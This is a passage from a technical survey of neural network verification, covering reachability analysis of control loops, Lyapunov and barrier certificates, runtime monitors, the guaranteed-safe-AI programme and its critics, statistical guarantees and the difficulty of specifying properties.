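This network always outputs $-x/2$, so the state halves at every step. From anywhere between −1 and 1, it is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. Interval arithmetic bounds the action between −0.5 and 0.5 and adds this to a state between −1 and 1, which puts the next state between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps the bound has grown to about 58, because intervals leave out the fact that a positive state always comes with a negative action. Linear relaxation keeps part of that connection. It can bound the action to within 0.25 of $-x/2$, which puts the next state between −0.75 and 0.75. After ten steps this bound is 0.056, still far above the true value but good enough for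 most purposes.

Real machines also move between control steps. Control engineers call the machine the plant and usually model it with differential equations. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the model can also be a hybrid automaton, which switches between several sets of equations. Many tools enclose the solutions with Taylor models, each a polynomial in the starting state and time plus an interval that covers the error. CROWN-Reach, from Huan Zhang's group, inserts the linear bounds from CROWN into these polynomials, which preserves the link between state and action from step to step. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which, unlike ordinary zonotopes, can have curved sides, and NNV uses star sets. If the result is too coarse, a tool can split the set of starting states and follow each piece separately.

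### Results for control loops in 2026

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition, has had a category for neural network control loops for eight years. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks come with differential equations, a network and a set of starting states. The table shows selected results. A dash means the tool has no reported result.

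| Benchmark | State variables | Requirement | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | keep a safe distance for 5 s while the car ahead brakes | proved, 3 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | climb to a set height within 5 s and stay there | proved, 33 s | proved, 58 min | unknown |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | avoid an obstacle and reach a goal in 6 s | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
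| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | same | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s |
| Airplane | 12 | keep position and angles within limits for 2 s | refuted, 7 s | refuted, 6 s | refuted, 2 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | stand almost still from 8 s to 10 s | proved for a smaller starting set | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | respect a speed limit for 40 s | unknown | – | unknown |

The navigation results show that training for robustness makes control loops, as well as single networks, easier to verify. CORA took about 180 times as long to verify the loop with the ordinary controller as with the robust one.

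The two hard cases at the bottom have small networks and few state variables. In the cart benchmark the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a tool must analyse the network 500 times, and its overestimates accumulate. CORA succeeded only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. For the spacecraft, the permitted speed depends on the distance to the target, and Sasaki and colleagues blame this non-linear requirement for the failures. The margin is also small. In the worst corner of the starting set, the craft moves at 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so even a 2% overestimate would make the proof fail. Simulations suggest that the spacecraft's controller is safe.

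Some results depend on details of the model that are easy to overlook. In one benchmark, a controller must swing a pendulum into a given range within half a second and keep it there. Three tools modeled the controller as updating its output every 0.05 seconds, and proved that it succeeds. The fourth, immrax from Georgia Tech, modeled the network as acting continuously, and found a run that fails. In another benchmark, networks advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid an intruder. For one of the starting descent rates, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the aircraft safe for ten seconds if the pilot always chooses the middle permitted acceleration. If the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder, both tools found a violation. The original requirement covers every choice the pilot might make at every step, but the tools checked only these fixed strategies.

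The networks in this category have at most a thousand neurons. The benchmarks and nearly all the verdicts were the same in 2026 as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some benchmarks. A proof of this kind also covers only a fixed period. For the cruise controller, it shows that the car keeps its distance for the first five seconds only.

### Certificates that hold for all time

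A safety certificate proves that the control loop stays safe with no time limit. It is a function that assigns a number to each state and must meet conditions that concern only one step of the loop. If these conditions hold for every state in a region, they also hold at every later step, so checking a single step is enough.

The oldest kind is the Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy. It is zero at the state where the system should come to rest and positive everywhere else, and it decreases at every step. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, use the following form. Let $B$ be a box of states, $x'$ the state that follows $x$ under the network's control, and $\rho$ and $\kappa$ positive constants. Then

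$$\text{for all } x \in B \text{ with } V(x) < \rho:\quad V(x') \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x) \ \text{ and } \ x' \in B.$$

If this holds, $V$ shrinks by at least the fraction $\kappa$ at every step. Every run that starts in $B$ with $V(x) < \rho$ therefore converges to the resting state. These starting states form the certified region of attraction. For the halving system above, $V(x) = |x|$ is a Lyapunov function with $\kappa = \tfrac12$.

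Some systems should stay safe without coming to rest. Here engineers use a barrier function, which marks out a set that the system cannot leave. Let $h(x) \le 0$ describe the permitted states. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, verify two conditions on a certificate $C$:

$$C(x) \le 0 \Rightarrow h(x) \le 0, \qquad\qquad C(x) \le 0 \Rightarrow C(x') \le 0.$$

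The first condition ensures that every state in the set $C(x) \le 0$ is permitted, and the second ensures that a system in this set stays in it. Barrier functions in the strict sense satisfy a somewhat stronger second condition, which also limits how fast $C$ may rise towards zero.

A car approaching a wall shows why the permitted states alone are not enough. Let $d$ be its distance from the wall in metres and $v$ its speed in metres per second, and suppose that it can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The permitted states are those with $d \ge 0$. A car 1 metre from the wall at a speed of 20 is in a permitted state, but it is about to crash. The stopping distance is $v^2/10$, so a suitable certificate is

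$$C(d, v) = \frac{v^2}{10} - d.$$

Under full braking $C$ stays constant until the car stops, so a car that starts with $C \le 0$ never reaches the wall.

This $C$ is also the largest value that $h = -d$ will take if the car brakes from now on. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the method associated with Tomlin, computes such worst future values for general systems, traditionally on a grid. With 100 grid points per state variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 points, but six variables need a trillion. Researchers therefore train a neural network to approximate the function. Because the approximation has errors, its set $C(x) \le 0$ may include states that lead to a crash, so the set still has to be verified.

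### How a verifier checks a certificate

A verifier for single networks can do this if developers first join the pieces into one network. The combined network takes the state $x$, applies the controller and the model to get $x'$, and evaluates the certificate at both. For the Lyapunov condition, Shi and colleagues use the output

$$g(x) = \min\{\rho - V(x),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(V(x') - (1-\kappa)V(x)) + p(x')\},$$

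where $p(x')$ is zero inside $B$ and positive outside. The first term is positive only where the condition applies, and the second only where it fails. The task is then to prove $g(x) \le 0$ for all $x$ in $B$, which is an ordinary property of a network. α,β-CROWN does it by branch and bound on the state variables. Yang and colleagues instead use MILP to search for a state with $C(x) \le 0$ and $h(x) \ge 0$, and for one with $C(x) \le 0$ and $C(x') \ge 0$. If neither exists, the certificate is valid.

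A certificate must be correct at every state in the box, which is a much larger region than a proof of local robustness covers. Developers usually train the certificate, and often the controller with it, on counterexamples until the verifier finds no more. As with adversarial training, the result can be correct but hard to verify, so Shi and colleagues train on computed bounds instead. Their method covers $B$ with small boxes and splits those whose bounds are still too loose. They tested it on a planar quadrotor, a model of a drone that moves and tilts only in a vertical plane. With full knowledge of the state, verification took 49 seconds, compared with 1.1 hours for the best earlier method, and the certified region was 16 times as large.

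Two benchmarks in VNN-COMP test this kind of problem. LSNC-ReLU, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed, uses the same type of quadrotor. Its network has only 275 parameters and takes six state variables. According to Ladner and colleagues, each of its 80 cases involves checking whether the certificate is correct throughout a random ring, $c_1 < V(x) < c_2$. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. NNV found nine counterexamples and PyRAT eight, but neither proved a single case. PyRAT had settled every case on the ACAS Xu networks, which have almost 50 times as many parameters, so parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a certificate is to check. α,β-CROWN had some advantage because its team trained the network with the kind of bounds that the tool computes, but Vibecheck did equally well without that connection.

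The other benchmark, cersyve, comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained and verified certificates for nine control tasks with two to six state variables, including a pendulum, lane keeping, a robot arm and a robot dog. For each task they supply an early version of the certificate and one trained further on counterexamples. The 2026 competition used 12 of these networks, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters each. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck settled all 12, proving six and refuting six, as expected if every early version is faulty and every later one valid. PyRAT and CORA missed one proof each. Finding faults was much easier than proving their absence. SobolBox, which treats the network as a black box and searches for bad inputs, found all six counterexamples but proved none of the other six networks.

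Both benchmarks simplify the physics. In LSNC-ReLU, a small ReLU network replaces the quadrotor's equations, and in the robot dog task, a network fitted to data replaces the whole closed loop. The verifier then doesn't have to handle sines and cosines, but the proof applies to the substitute. It holds for the original system only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

### Guarding an unverified network

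A certificate can also protect a system whose main controller nobody has verified, through an approach called runtime assurance. A monitor switches between a complex controller, which normally acts, and a simple backup. Lui Sha and colleagues developed an early version in the 1990s, the Simplex architecture (unrelated to the simplex method for linear constraints), so that engineers could install new control software without trusting it. Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. The shield can replace unsafe actions during training as well as afterwards.

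Yang and colleagues describe using a verified certificate as the monitor. At each step, the monitor uses the model to calculate the state the network's action would lead to. If that state satisfies $C(x') \le 0$, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup controller acts, and the second condition guarantees that the next state remains in the safe set.

Suppose the car is 70 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, its network keeps the speed constant, and the monitor checks once a second. One more second at this speed would leave 50 metres, and the car needs 40 to stop, so the monitor allows it. At the next check, another second would leave only 30 metres, so the backup controller brakes and the car stops 10 metres from the wall. This works whatever the network does, so the network can be any size, and developers can retrain it without repeating the proof. They need to verify only the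 certificate, the backup controller and the switching between the network and the backup controller.

The monitor is only as reliable as its certificate. Yang and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that uses a learned value function to determine when to switch from an agile controller to a recovery controller. They point out that without verification of such a function, the robot can be in a state classified as safe and still violate the constraint later.

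### Objections

The most common complaint about guards is that they are over-cautious. A guard has to allow for the worst conditions in its model. If the road may be wet and the car can then brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance from 20 metres per second doubles to 80 metres. On a dry road, the guard would then intervene 40 metres before the car needed to brake. With learned certificates, training on counterexamples also tends to shrink the safe set, because a smaller set satisfies the conditions more easily and an empty one satisfies them trivially. In some experiments by Yang and colleagues, the set disappeared altogether.

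Better training recovers some of the safe states that an overly cautious certificate excludes. Yang and colleagues look for permitted states that are outside the certified set but from which the system enters it in one step. These states are safe too, so the training program pushes the certificate to include them. Shi and colleagues add a term to the training loss that rewards a large certified region. These methods address caution caused by a poor certificate, but a car that can't measure its grip must still allow for a wet road.

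A guard also needs an accurate estimate of the state. If the car's sensor reads 50 metres when the wall is 35 metres away, the monitor calculates a margin of 10 metres for a car that can no longer stop. The proof can be extended to include the estimation error. Shi and colleagues also verified a quadrotor whose controller receives only sensor outputs, from which a separate component, an observer, estimates the state. They added the estimation errors to the state variables, so the certificate covers both. The proof then took 0.8 hours instead of 49 seconds, although the best earlier method had needed 8.9 hours for a region 164 times smaller. This approach requires a formula for what the sensors report in each state, which exists for many simple instruments but hardly for a camera.

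The most serious limitation is that researchers have found verified certificates mainly for systems with few state variables. Yang and colleagues report that most earlier methods handled fewer than four, or up to eight in systems with a special structure. Verifying even a fairly small certificate with four state variables could take more than two hours. Their own techniques reached six variables, and they expect the same difficulties to return in larger systems, because counterexamples become rarer and harder to find while the computation needed for a proof typically grows exponentially.

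Defenders of guards can answer that a guard needs only the variables that matter for safety. The car's monitor uses distance and speed, even if the driving network processes thousands of inputs. This works well when a simple manoeuvre such as braking makes the system safe. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup controller has to keep flying it, and the certificate needs many more variables. Reachability analysis can handle the 12 state variables of a full quadrotor, but so far only for a few seconds of flight.

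## How much a proof can promise about the real world

The guards and certificates in the previous section protect cars and drones as equations describe them. Some researchers want to prove things about what AI systems do in the real world. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that people can keep control of very capable AI only through machines with proven limits. Their examples were computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that stops working outside a permitted area or after a set time. Other researchers doubt that a proof can support such claims and treat it as only one piece of evidence among several.

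### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, set out the general form of the more ambitious programme. Its co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, as well as Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex, and Sanjit Seshia of the Berkeley "verified AI" group, so the programme has some support among people who verify networks and control loops themselves.

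The scheme has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. It is an environment model like those for cars and aircraft, though its scope may be much wider. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

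The braking car already has all three on a small scale. Its world model is the formula for the stopping distance, its specification requires that the distance to the wall never drop below zero, and its proof is the argument that full braking keeps the certificate $C$ constant. Dalrymple and colleagues want similar guarantees for systems in uncertain surroundings. One can write such a guarantee as

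$$\text{for all } M \in \mathcal{M}:\quad P_M(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of world models that people consider possible, $P_M(\text{harm})$ is the probability of harm in model $M$ when the AI system acts, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit.

The limit that a verifier can prove on the probability of a crash depends on which models $\mathcal{M}$ contains. Suppose the car is 60 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 metres per second. It needs 40 metres to stop on a dry road and 80 on a wet one. If $\mathcal{M}$ contains a dry-road model and a wet-road model, no useful limit is provable, because the car hits the wall in the wet-road model. If $\mathcal{M}$ contains a single model in which one road in a thousand is wet, the car crashes with probability 0.001, and a verifier can prove any limit of 0.001 or higher. But if the car actually drives where one road in ten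 is wet, it crashes 100 times as often as the model predicts, even though every step of the proof is correct.

In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann calls for a modelling language that can express uncertainty both with and without known probabilities. Ammann also suggests specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to what it would be if the system did nothing. Such specifications are useful where harm can happen anyway. For example, nobody can promise that a power grid will never black out, but it may be possible to show that a new controller adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a blackout.

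Supporters insist on proofs largely because they expect adversaries. If one input in a billion makes a system fail, ordinary users will rarely come across it and tests will probably miss it, but a hostile person or a very capable AI system can search for it. A proof rules out such an input, provided that the attack stays within the world model. It doesn't protect against an attacker who can do something the model leaves out.

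Their other reason is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. An untrusted AI system can search for the proof, and a small, trusted program can check it. Without this, it is hard to see how anyone could produce proofs on the scale the programme needs.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put the scheme into practice since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. In a note in ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a background document for this work, Dalrymple points out that the major AI companies' approaches do not aim at proof-like guarantees. Dalrymple launched the programme to show that such guarantees are feasible.

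The original plan centred on a "gatekeeper", a system that lets a powerful AI act only through a process that verifies its safety. It is a much larger version of the guard described in the previous section. ARIA intended to demonstrate gatekeepers in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, and hoped the results would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way. It set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning.

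ARIA cancelled that part in late 2025. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the needed abilities without ARIA's help. By then Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team. Ammann, who has since become director, moved the £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also concedes in a thesis of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

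The programme, worth £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, runs until the end of 2027. Its first application is cybersecurity. ARIA funds teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Another funded project, Keystone, involves Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes its subject as the software that serves large language models to users. The team wants to prove, among other things, that one customer's queries cannot leak to another customer on the same graphics processor.

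These targets are worthwhile, but they are also the easiest for the approach, because a program is already a formal object and a model can match it closely. There is a good precedent in HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which attackers failed to break formally verified components on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. Success with firewalls would show that AI makes proofs about software affordable. It would be weak evidence about grids or drones, which Ammann lists as later applications and for which the guarantees promised in the thesis are relative to a formal model.

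### Dickson's argument

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* criticises the programme for this gap between the model and the real system. Dickson first points out that no drone comes with a proof that it cannot crash, and no DNA synthesiser with a proof that it cannot produce smallpox. Such proofs would be worth a lot of money, so if they were remotely practical, a few should exist by now.

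The closest example Dickson finds is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the code would not fail because of bugs. Their proof did not cover parachutes, dust or defective transistors. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

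From here the argument goes in five steps.

1. **Proofs concern symbols.** A proof follows from rules, and we have no complete set of rules for physical, biological or social systems. Even self-driving cars, with huge investment behind them, rely on world models that are rough approximations. A proof can therefore cover only the approximation.
2. **Most of the serious threats are too complex to model.** To predict whether a new virus would harm people, Dickson argues, one would have to simulate it inside a human body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one cell, chosen for its simplicity, for 20 minutes of simulated time. The body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation looks harder still, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context, and nobody knows in advance whose minds to model.
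3. **Nobody can measure the starting conditions.** A perfect model of the body would still need data about a particular body. Scientists at Google spent years mapping one millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate a whole brain would take more than a billion terabytes.
4. **AI will not rescue the approach soon.** AI helps with finding proofs, but the harder work is in modelling and specification. Experts have already put millions of hours into those, so Dickson expects little from AI systems that merely match experts. Help from systems far above human level would come too late.
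5. **A proof does not identify its machine.** A buyer can check that a proof is valid but not that the machine on the table is the one it describes. That would take continual physical inspection, and the user of an online chatbot cannot inspect anything.

The first step is right, as every proof about ACAS Xu illustrates, but it matters less than it seems to because engineers often don't need an exact model. The car's guard, for example, doesn't simulate tyres. It needs only a pessimistic braking rate that the car can always achieve. The second step therefore depends on whether anyone can justify a pessimistic model that still allows the system to do something useful. This is fairly easy for braking. But for an unfamiliar virus, the only safe assumption may be that every unfamiliar sequence is dangerous, and a synthesiser using this assumption would block most new research.

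The third step is weaker on its own, because a proof can cover a range of starting states, as reachability analysis does. Rough measurements are therefore enough if the model tolerates them.

Dickson's fourth point is now partly out of date. AI systems write proofs on a scale that seemed out of reach in 2024, and *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports security proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. If attacks on software count as a serious threat, AI support arrived much earlier than Dickson expected. But Dickson had already granted that AI would help with this part of the work, and the results don't show comparable progress on models of cells or societies.

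Ammann's thesis addresses the fifth step by listing as an open problem how an outsider can know that a proof applies to the system in question. It suggests that confidential computing and supply-chain security may help.

### The replies

One reader objected beneath the essay that Dickson had refuted claims nobody was making. Tegmark and Omohundro propose synthesisers that cannot make certain known pathogens, not a way to predict what an arbitrary piece of DNA would do to a human body.

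A narrower requirement of this sort might be

$$\text{for all } s:\quad \text{if the machine accepts } s,\ \text{no stretch of 50 letters in } s \text{ appears in } L,$$

where $s$ is a DNA sequence that someone orders and $L$ is a list of stretches from dangerous genomes. This is a statement about strings of letters. One can prove it of the control software without any biology. The biology comes in when experts draw up $L$, and no proof shows that their list is complete.

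The requirement also applies only to the software, so a customer can escape it by replacing the software. Tegmark and Omohundro foresee this and want hardware with sensors that detect tampering and erase its cryptographic keys. Dickson's first point applies again here, because whether a sensor detects a drill depends on physics.

Omohundro also replied, pointing out that engineers already calculate how likely a system is to fail. They use handbooks of models and measured values, such as the viscosity of lubricants and the fatigue load of ball bearings, which come from physics and experiments. Omohundro would like those calculations to come with proofs. Where no physical theory exists, experiments alone can support a probabilistic model, as long as conditions in use match those in the experiments.

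Omohundro also argues that we should design systems so that people can verify their safety, instead of trying to prove something about whatever already exists. Kuper and colleagues gave the same advice for networks, and the results for robustly trained controllers support it. The advice helps only with what designers can choose, so they can simplify a controller but not the behavior of pedestrians.

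The two sides disagree less about narrow claims than their tone suggests. Dickson expects verified code to be valuable in power plants and water treatment, and proofs about approximate world models to make self-driving cars safer. But Dickson denies that anyone can prove a car will not crash or a chatbot will never misinform. The two sides still disagree about how much narrow guarantees would help against the threats that led Tegmark and Omohundro to ask for proofs. For example, a list of known pathogens protects well against someone who wants to copy one, but poorly against someone who can invent one.

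### Guarantees with probabilities

Engineers who have to deliver a working car or medical device tend to start by asking what guarantee is achievable. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) addressed this question in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. They concluded that existing methods provide no provable guarantee for such systems, and that a statistical guarantee is the realistic goal.

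Bensalem and colleagues point out that neural networks operate in open, changing surroundings and are too large for exact analysis. Engineers can at least hope that ordinary safety-critical software contains no faults, but failures of learned components are so easy to find that they think a perfect component is unlikely for any real task. The requirements can also conflict, since making a network more robust often makes it less accurate.

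Their measure of safety is the probability that the network $N$ gives a wrong answer on an input drawn from actual use:

$$G_N = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}[N(x) \neq f(x)]\; O(x).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the correct answer, the bracket is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and $O(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ occurs. Engineers call $O$ the operational profile. The result is the probability of failure on demand, a quantity used in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics.

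The error has three sources. Training may miss the best weights for the chosen kind of network. Even the best weights may leave some error because the network is too small or has the wrong structure. Finally, any network will make some errors because the correct answer is uncertain, for instance when two people label the same image differently. Developers can reduce the first source by training better and the second by changing the design, but to reduce the third they have to change the data.

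The approximate maximum function $g$ from the first section shows how this differs from a proof. A verifier refutes the 0.1 requirement. The violations cover about 1.6% of the square, so if all inputs are equally likely, the probability of failure is about 0.016, which may be acceptable in some uses. But if half of the inputs in actual use fall in the region where the violations occur, the same network fails with probability 0.5. An adversary who can choose the inputs can raise that to 1. People who worry about adversaries therefore want a statement about all inputs, and a failure rate from normal operation doesn't reassure them.

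Testing also becomes impractical as a way to demonstrate safety when the permitted failure rate is very low. If a system fails each independent test with probability $p$, it passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$, which falls below 5% when $n$ exceeds about $3/p$. So $n$ tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that $p$ is at most about $3/n$. If the collision-avoidance system had passed all of its 1.5 million simulated encounters, we could conclude that it fails in at most about two encounters per million, provided that the simulated encounters resembled real ones. For failures that could destroy an airliner, regulators commonly aim for a rate below one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight.

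Bensalem and colleagues propose combining testing with other methods. They first analyse and simulate the whole system to see how an error by the network would affect it, and then examine the network itself. In their workflow, developers search for failures and for decisions that people would find inexplicable, and improve the network until they find no more. They use formal verification only after this step. Once the system is in use, they use recorded data to estimate whether it will run without failure for a given period, such as the next hour.

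This order of work is sensible, but it doesn't settle how to get from a statistical guarantee about the network to one about the vehicle, which Bensalem and colleagues present as an open research problem. The word "provable" in their title applies to the statistical reasoning. The operational profile is still an assumption, much as the world model is for Dalrymple and colleagues.

### Proofs as evidence for a regulator

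A regulator deciding whether a system may operate often relies on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists formal verification as one kind of evidence among others, such as expert judgement. For a proof, it calls for sound reasoning, tools qualified for the job, traceable assumptions and a verified model that corresponds to the system as built. Dickson would presumably agree with that list. But a gap in one piece of evidence need not invalidate a safety case, because other pieces may cover it. Engineers can use simulations to look for situations that the world model leaves out, and monitoring to check whether its assumptions hold in operation.

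Aviation already combines proofs and tests for conventional software, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has looked at extending this to neural networks. In April 2023, EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published a report called *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA). "Learning assurance" is EASA's name for the planned steps that give confidence in a component trained on data.

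The report's main example is a convolutional network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Nobody can write down the right estimate for every set of sensor readings, but some properties are easy to state. A small disturbance in the readings should change the estimate only a little, and signs of greater wear should never increase it. An engineer can verify both properties without knowing when the bearing will fail. Checking the estimate's accuracy still requires comparing it with real bearings. The network advises on maintenance and does not steer anything, so its errors are easier to catch than those of ACAS Xu.

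Rules for neural networks are less developed than those for ordinary software. Bensalem and colleagues complained in 2023 that standards and guidelines offered high-level principles and left the concrete methods to interpretation. EASA extended its guidance in 2024 to cover systems that work together with people, and in November 2025 it released proposed rules on trustworthy AI for comment. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have drafted a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aircraft products that contain machine learning.

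Some advocates of formal methods now make claims limited enough to use in a safety case. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for protecting AI systems and the computers they run on, ranks verifying security properties ninth in importance. It says that proofs could secure large parts of the vulnerable software but could not remove every risk.

### What the two sides would have to settle

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the developer of Hypothesis, a tool for testing programs, distinguishes four levels: what must always be true, the description of what a system does, the system as built, and physical reality. Every step from one level to the next can go wrong. Much of the dispute is about how well people can manage these steps, and it comes down to four questions.

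The first limit is specification. Bensalem and colleagues regard the lack of specifications as one of the main differences between learned components and ordinary software. Ammann treats filling this gap as a partly political task, and calls for procedures by which the people a system affects can deliberate about acceptable risks, and for ways to combine their conflicting preferences. If such procedures yield only vague or contested requirements, a better verifier won't help.

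Verification of ordinary code scales better than Bensalem and colleagues suggest. They argue that it already struggles with a few thousand lines and so has little hope with networks of millions of neurons, but Astrée checks programs of a few million lines for run-time errors. Networks may still be harder to verify. Ammann places hope in certificates, which an AI system can find by extensive search and a small program can check with little computation. But for the certificates in the previous section, checking was the bottleneck once a system had more than a handful of state variables.

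Composition matters to both sides because nobody expects to verify a car or a power grid in one piece. Ammann hopes that category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures combine, will provide a common language for combining models of software, physics and chance. Bensalem and colleagues want to extend statistical guarantees from the network to the whole system. Neither has shown that their approach works for a system of realistic size.

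The remaining problem is translation into a formal language. As AI does more of this work, errors become more likely to be in definitions that nobody read closely than in proofs. Ammann acknowledges that trust then concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, and is funding tools to help people audit them. If a small team can reliably audit what thousands of AI agents produce, much of Dickson's fourth point no longer applies. The first would remain, because even a carefully audited model of a road can misrepresent icy conditions.

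## Whether the intended property can be written down

Katz and colleagues could write down their ten properties for ACAS Xu because each of the network's five inputs has a physical meaning. To cover intruders straight ahead, they only had to limit one angle to a range. A network that takes camera images has thousands of inputs, and no single input represents a pedestrian or a stop sign, so a property about either can't be written by limiting one input to a range.

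*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) gives the example of a car that must slow down as soon as a stop sign appears in front of it. Stating this as a rule about pixels would require describing every position, shape, angle and colour in which a stop sign can appear. This difficulty remains even if the surroundings and the people in them are entirely predictable. Researchers therefore prove narrower properties and hope these capture enough of what they want.

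### Kinds of property

Xie and colleagues repeat a list of nine overlapping kinds of property, which include fairness and requirements on behaviour over time. Four kinds are especially common for single networks. For image networks the usual choice is local robustness:

$$\text{for all } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x\rVert_\infty \le \delta:\quad F(x') = F(x).$$

$F(x)$ is the label the network gives to $x$, and $\lVert x' - x\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change in any single input. The table compares this property with the other three.

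| Kind | Formula | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | as above | slightly altered photographs keep their label | the label is wrong to begin with, or the image differs by more than $\delta$ |
| Input-output rule | $x \in X \Rightarrow f(x) \in Y$ | property 3 of ACAS Xu | the input lies outside $X$, or the output is a poor choice within $Y$ |
| Monotonicity | $x \le x' \Rightarrow f(x) \ge f(x')$ | more wear never raises a bearing's estimated remaining life | every estimate is ten times too high |
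| Error bound | $\lvert f(x) - r(x)\rvert \le \varepsilon$ | a database index predicts roughly where a record is stored | the reference $r$ is wrong |

An error bound is the strongest of these because $r(x)$ gives the right answer for every input. The bound requires a slower but reliable way to compute that answer, such as looking up the record in a database.

Engineers can sometimes check an answer without knowing the best one. Ladner and colleagues describe a power-grid benchmark in which a neural network predicts generator settings. The settings must balance the power at every node and keep lines, generators and voltages within their limits, up to a tolerance. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties and refuted six. Settings that satisfy all the properties may still be needlessly expensive, but they won't overload a line by more than the tolerance.

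Perception tasks have neither a reference formula nor a list of constraints like these, so local robustness is often the only property left to specify. The version for object detectors is weaker still. In a benchmark based on the detector YOLO, the property holds if at least one predicted box still contains the right object after every small change to the image, even if the detector also reports a pedestrian who isn't there. α,β-CROWN proved this property in 66 of 72 cases.

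### How little the proved regions cover

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, found that the neighbourhoods that verifiers can handle around an image are usually too small to contain other images from the test set. A proof about one photograph of a stop sign therefore usually doesn't cover another photograph of one.

The MetaRoom benchmark is meant to describe changes that a robot would actually meet. Its networks recognise 20 kinds of indoor object, and the properties require that the label stay the same when the camera moves or turns slightly. Ladner and colleagues give typical limits of 0.00001 metres, a fraction of the width of a hair, and 0.00025 degrees. Covering one metre of movement along a single line would take about 50,000 such proofs.

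The limits are so small partly because of how the benchmark encodes movement. Its developers compute the images that the camera would record during the movement and note the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The verifier then has to consider every image whose pixels stay within those ranges. This set lets each of the 5,376 input values vary independently, whereas a real movement changes them together. If the camera moves far enough to shift the picture by one pixel, each pixel along the edge of a dark chair against a white wall can range from dark to white, so the set includes images in which the edge has any pattern. Larger movements therefore add more images that no camera could take, and the network may fail on those.

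The three best tools in 2026 settled 99 of the 100 MetaRoom cases, with 93 proofs and six counterexamples. The proofs hold for the real movements because the box contains all of them. The counterexamples are harder to interpret because they may be images the camera could never produce.

The problem is worse for sentences. The safeNLP benchmark contains two small networks, one that detects when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human and one that screens medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, called an embedding. The benchmark's developers rephrase a sentence in several ways, embed all the versions and draw the smallest box around them. The network must give every point in the box the same label, so the box stands in for "all sentences with this meaning".

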